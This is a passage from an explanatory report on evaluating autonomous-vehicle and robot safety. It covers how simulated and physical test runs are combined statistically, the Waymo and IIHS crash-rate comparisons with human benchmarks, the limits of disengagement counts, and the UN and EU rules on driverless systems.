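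Finally, the test bounds only the recorded cost. If a bumper switch misses half of all contacts, the bound excludes them too. Even with perfect detection, discounting gives later harm less weight. At a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that enters a hazard at step 140 and never leaves has a total discounted cost of 24.5, which meets a limit of 25.

### Correcting simulated results with a few physical runs

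Once the new controller has permission to run under supervision, its developers still need to estimate its violation rate, and physical runs remain scarce. They can reduce the number required by combining many simulated runs with a few physical ones. For each physical run, the tester also runs a simulated copy of the same scenario. The combined estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \beta\, g_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \beta\, g_i)$$

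where $y_i$ is the physical result in scenario *i*, $g_i$ is the simulated result in the same scenario, and the $g_j$ are results from *N* additional simulated scenarios. The first sum gives a precise but possibly biased figure, and the second corrects the bias. With β = 1, this is prediction-powered inference. The method of control variates instead chooses β to make the estimate as precise as possible.

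Suppose the controller violates a constraint in 5% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired scenarios, the violation rate is 8% in simulation and 12% in physical runs. With β = 1, the estimate is 5% + (12% − 8%) = 9%. This is lower than the 12% from the physical runs alone because those 50 scenarios were harder than average in simulation.

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and physical results in the same scenario. With the best β and a very large number of simulated runs, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction ρ², which is 81% for a correlation of 0.9 but only 9% for 0.3. A fixed β of 1 can increase the variance. In the earlier example of 100 paired scenarios, where the simulator predicted 4 of 18 physical violations, the correlation is 0.28. The best β would reduce the variance by at most 8%, while β = 1 would increase it by about 7%.

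Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used prediction-powered inference to evaluate two controllers for a robot arm. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used control variates for a self-driving car and a four-legged robot. The savings followed the correlation closely:

| Test | What the team measured | Correlation | Reported saving in physical tests |
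|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, first controller | Partial success at placing objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm, second controller, four starting positions | Same | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm, second controller, three easier positions | Same | −0.05 | None |
| Car at intersections | Distance to the nearest vehicle | 0.995 | 83% (138 tests instead of 807) |
| Four-legged robot | Error in following speed commands | 0.07 | Almost none |

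The car's result was so good because its simulator rebuilt drives that the car had just made under the same controller. The arm's simulator had to predict whether a gripper would hold an object, which is much harder. The arm's sample sizes are also easy to misread, because the first controller's 60 "trials" were 60 objects with five physical attempts each, or 300 attempts.

For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues tried to raise the low correlation by training a small model to predict the physical result from the simulated one and the speed command. The correlation rose to 0.62, and they claim that matching the new precision without simulation would take 38% more physical tests. But their published variances differ by only 6%, which corresponds to about 6% more tests. The 38% figure appears to leave out the physical runs used to train the model.

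The two methods also differ in how far their intervals can be trusted. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that are valid for any number of runs. They warn that the control-variate intervals rely on an estimated variance, which can be too low when there are few physical runs. In their check between two simulators, the control-variate intervals missed the true average more often as the number of simulated runs grew.

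Both methods require the additional simulated scenarios to come from the same mix of conditions as the physical ones, which is hard to arrange. The arm's physical tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulated objects came from a separate digital collection. If the objects in that collection were easier to grasp, the combined estimate would be too high. The paired runs could not correct this error because they involve only the physical objects and their simulated copies.

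Physical runs often have no matching simulated run, for instance because nobody recorded the exact starting position. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict physical results from other sources, such as earlier controllers, other regions or unrelated simulations, and uses its predictions in place of the missing simulated results. A separate set of physical runs corrects the model's errors, so training a bad model wastes effort but doesn't bias the estimate. The method reduced variance by up to 38.4%, equivalent to running 62% more physical tests.

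None of these results concerns a violation rate, and rare violations are a difficult case. In MANIGUARD's paired tableware tests, every simulated result was zero, so the formula would reduce to the physical average and save no physical tests. Luo and colleagues point out that their method estimates only averages and gives little information about rare, severe outcomes.

Testers can also combine simulated and physical results to look for failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) applies control variates to small groups of similar scenarios to find those in which the target system is likely to fail. A tester could use this to choose scenarios for the next physical runs, but should leave those runs out of the estimate of the overall violation rate or reweight them.

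## Evidence from public roads

On public roads, researchers count crashes, injuries and deaths and divide them by the distance driven, because no simulator is there to record constraint violations at each step. The other road users are real people who don't follow a simulator's rules. The company running the cars also chooses where they drive and changes the software during the count.

Most of the published evidence comes from Waymo, which runs a driverless ride-hailing service in several US cities. Its software is part of a commercial system with its own sensors, can ask a human agent for information in confusing situations, and is not ranked on CARLA or MetaDrive. Waymo's road record therefore doesn't show whether a research controller such as TransFuser++ would be safe in traffic.

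### How far a fleet must drive

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound used earlier for test episodes also works for miles:

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

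*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles if one death occurs and about 578 million if two occur.

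Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, but objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters little over 5 billion miles, because a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would still have about 44 deaths. It doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from a binomial model. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

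Injuries are easier to study because they are much more common. Waymo uses a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, the same formula requires only about 800,000 miles without an injury crash.

### Waymo's published record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

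| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals are Poisson intervals based on those counts, and they are slightly too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the human crash rate.

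The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected.

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's test requires those miles to be free of deaths. Waymo's total also combines many versions of the software, so a new version could be more dangerous than the average and barely change the combined rate at first. Waymo replies that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that researchers also combine versions when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking.

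### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison of automated cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts with the crash reports that US law requires from operators of automated vehicles. At the time, these included almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers rarely report such minor contact, so a direct comparison would overstate how often automated cars crash relative to human drivers.

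The team read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%) of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles. The team could not calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo had published the necessary mileage.

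| Crashes | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hitting the car in front | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers. The cyclist figure is too uncertain to be useful, since it is compatible with anything from a rate 62% lower than that of human drivers to one almost four times as high.

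None of these Waymo crashes was fatal, but that is weak evidence that Waymo has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and none about a third of the time. The rate is twice RAND's because it counts each vehicle in a fatal crash separately and covers only city roads, not motorways. At the higher rate, the zero-failure test requires 136 million miles instead of 275 million.

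Changes in the software are also hard to track from the yearly figures. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. These rates are based on 16 and 47 crashes, so the 95% interval for the ratio of the 2024 rate to the 2023 rate is wide, from about 0.38 to 1.19. The cars may have become safer, but the mix of cities also changed, and the difference could be due to chance.

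### The choice of human benchmark

The two comparisons use very different human rates for some cities. The last column removes Waymo's correction for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which it puts at 32% of the total:

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
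| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

The correction explains nearly all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, the benchmarks remain far apart even without the correction, probably because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area. Dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.

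Waymo's adjustment is reasonable but makes a large difference. Waymo's current injury-crash rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is 90% below the company's own benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS benchmark. The second comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because it mixes different years and counts every injury crash Waymo reports but only those the police recorded for human drivers. Waymo's rate is still lower, but the size of its advantage is much less certain than the narrow statistical intervals suggest.

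Human averages also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car that beats the average may still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change the current level of safety, and that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. Insurance data provide a somewhat stricter test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which the cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance.

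A fleet's crash rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles among US drivers rather than the rate of crashes. In 2022, US drivers had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using 1.9 as the benchmark instead of 3.3 would make the fleet's crash rate relative to US drivers look about 1.8 times as high as it is.

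The results don't show how the cars would perform on motorways, which both studies leave out, or in snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this because they had no mileage data broken down by speed limit.

### Empty cars and company reports

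A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined how empty cars affect injury rates, using 167 driverless crashes. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

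Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which makes its injury figures look better than the driving alone would justify. But empty cars can't explain the whole safety advantage. Waymo points out that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

Waymo also has an interest in the result. Its crash reports and mileage are public, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The IIHS study is only partly independent, because it uses Waymo's mileage figures. However, Waymo would have had to report about three times its true mileage to explain the whole difference in the overall crash rate.

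Company descriptions of crashes are a less obvious source of bias. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions. Separate data on the points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of these that way. The descriptions could also mislead human readers, which casts some doubt on the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars hit the car in front only twice.

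Jang therefore used the contact data to study rear-end crashes. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 0.12 times for every time another vehicle rear-ended them (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a human ratio of 1. The IIHS counts of 2 and 13 give a similar ratio of 0.15. Jang's method needs no mileage data, so it can include companies that publish none, but it can't show how often they crash.

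### Why disengagements are a poor measure

During supervised testing, a disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes over or the software hands back control. Disengagements per mile are easy to count, but most takeovers may prevent nothing, and a car can break a rule without anyone taking over. Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 20 | 5 |
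| Collisions that the takeovers prevented | 1 | 4 |
| Collisions that happened anyway | 0 | 1 |

Company A has four times as many disengagements as company B, but without a safety driver its software would have caused one collision, compared with five for company B. Company B could reduce its disengagements further by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. Testing on easier roads also reduces disengagements.

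A developer can replay a takeover in simulation to see whether it prevented a collision, but the answer depends on the simulator. Driverless cars have no safety driver, so developers can't use takeovers to evaluate a system once it is in driverless service.

Takeovers can also distort crash statistics. If a driver grabs the wheel just before impact, the car is technically under human control when it crashes. Teoh and colleagues avoided this distortion by counting such crashes as automated driving.

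### Can simulation stand in for road miles?

Because deaths are rare, developers also study fatal crashes in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These simulations show how the software handles known human crashes, but not whether it would cause new ones.

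*TeraSim* (2025) instead used simulated traffic to estimate a crash rate for Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. In about 6,000 runs, the program crashed once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate on real roads. The program received the exact positions of surrounding objects, so poor perception did not cause the crashes. However, because the human rate comes from real roads, the comparison can't separate the effect of bad planning from the effect of simulated traffic that is more dangerous than real traffic.

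To test whether CARLA's driving score or infraction rates predict road safety, researchers would need simulated results and road crash rates for each of several systems. The CARLA and MetaDrive studies covered here provide only simulated results, and Waymo and IIHS provide only road results, so there is no basis here for converting a benchmark score into a crash rate.

### What regulators accept

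Regulators can accept simulation as part of the evidence for approving an automated vehicle if the developer shows that the simulator is credible. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, includes a credibility assessment for this purpose.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted international rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need audited safety management, and their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Autonomous Vehicle International adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This is a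 higher standard than matching the average human crash rate.

The forum's work also includes a parallel set of global technical rules. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and real-world testing, followed by monitoring once the vehicles are in use. Requiring all three kinds of test does not by itself require simulated results to match physical ones within a stated margin. A developer could pass the track tests with a simulator that underestimates collisions in conditions those tests did not cover.

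Assessors may use virtual tests for some of their checks on a manufacturer's claims. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of this part of the draft UN regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, such tests should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. By that standard, results from a simulator checked only against braking tests on a dry track should not count as evidence about braking on ice.

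How strict the assessment would be in practice was still unsettled in late 2026. In September, a UN working party was reviewing a revised guide to interpreting the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but described them as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.
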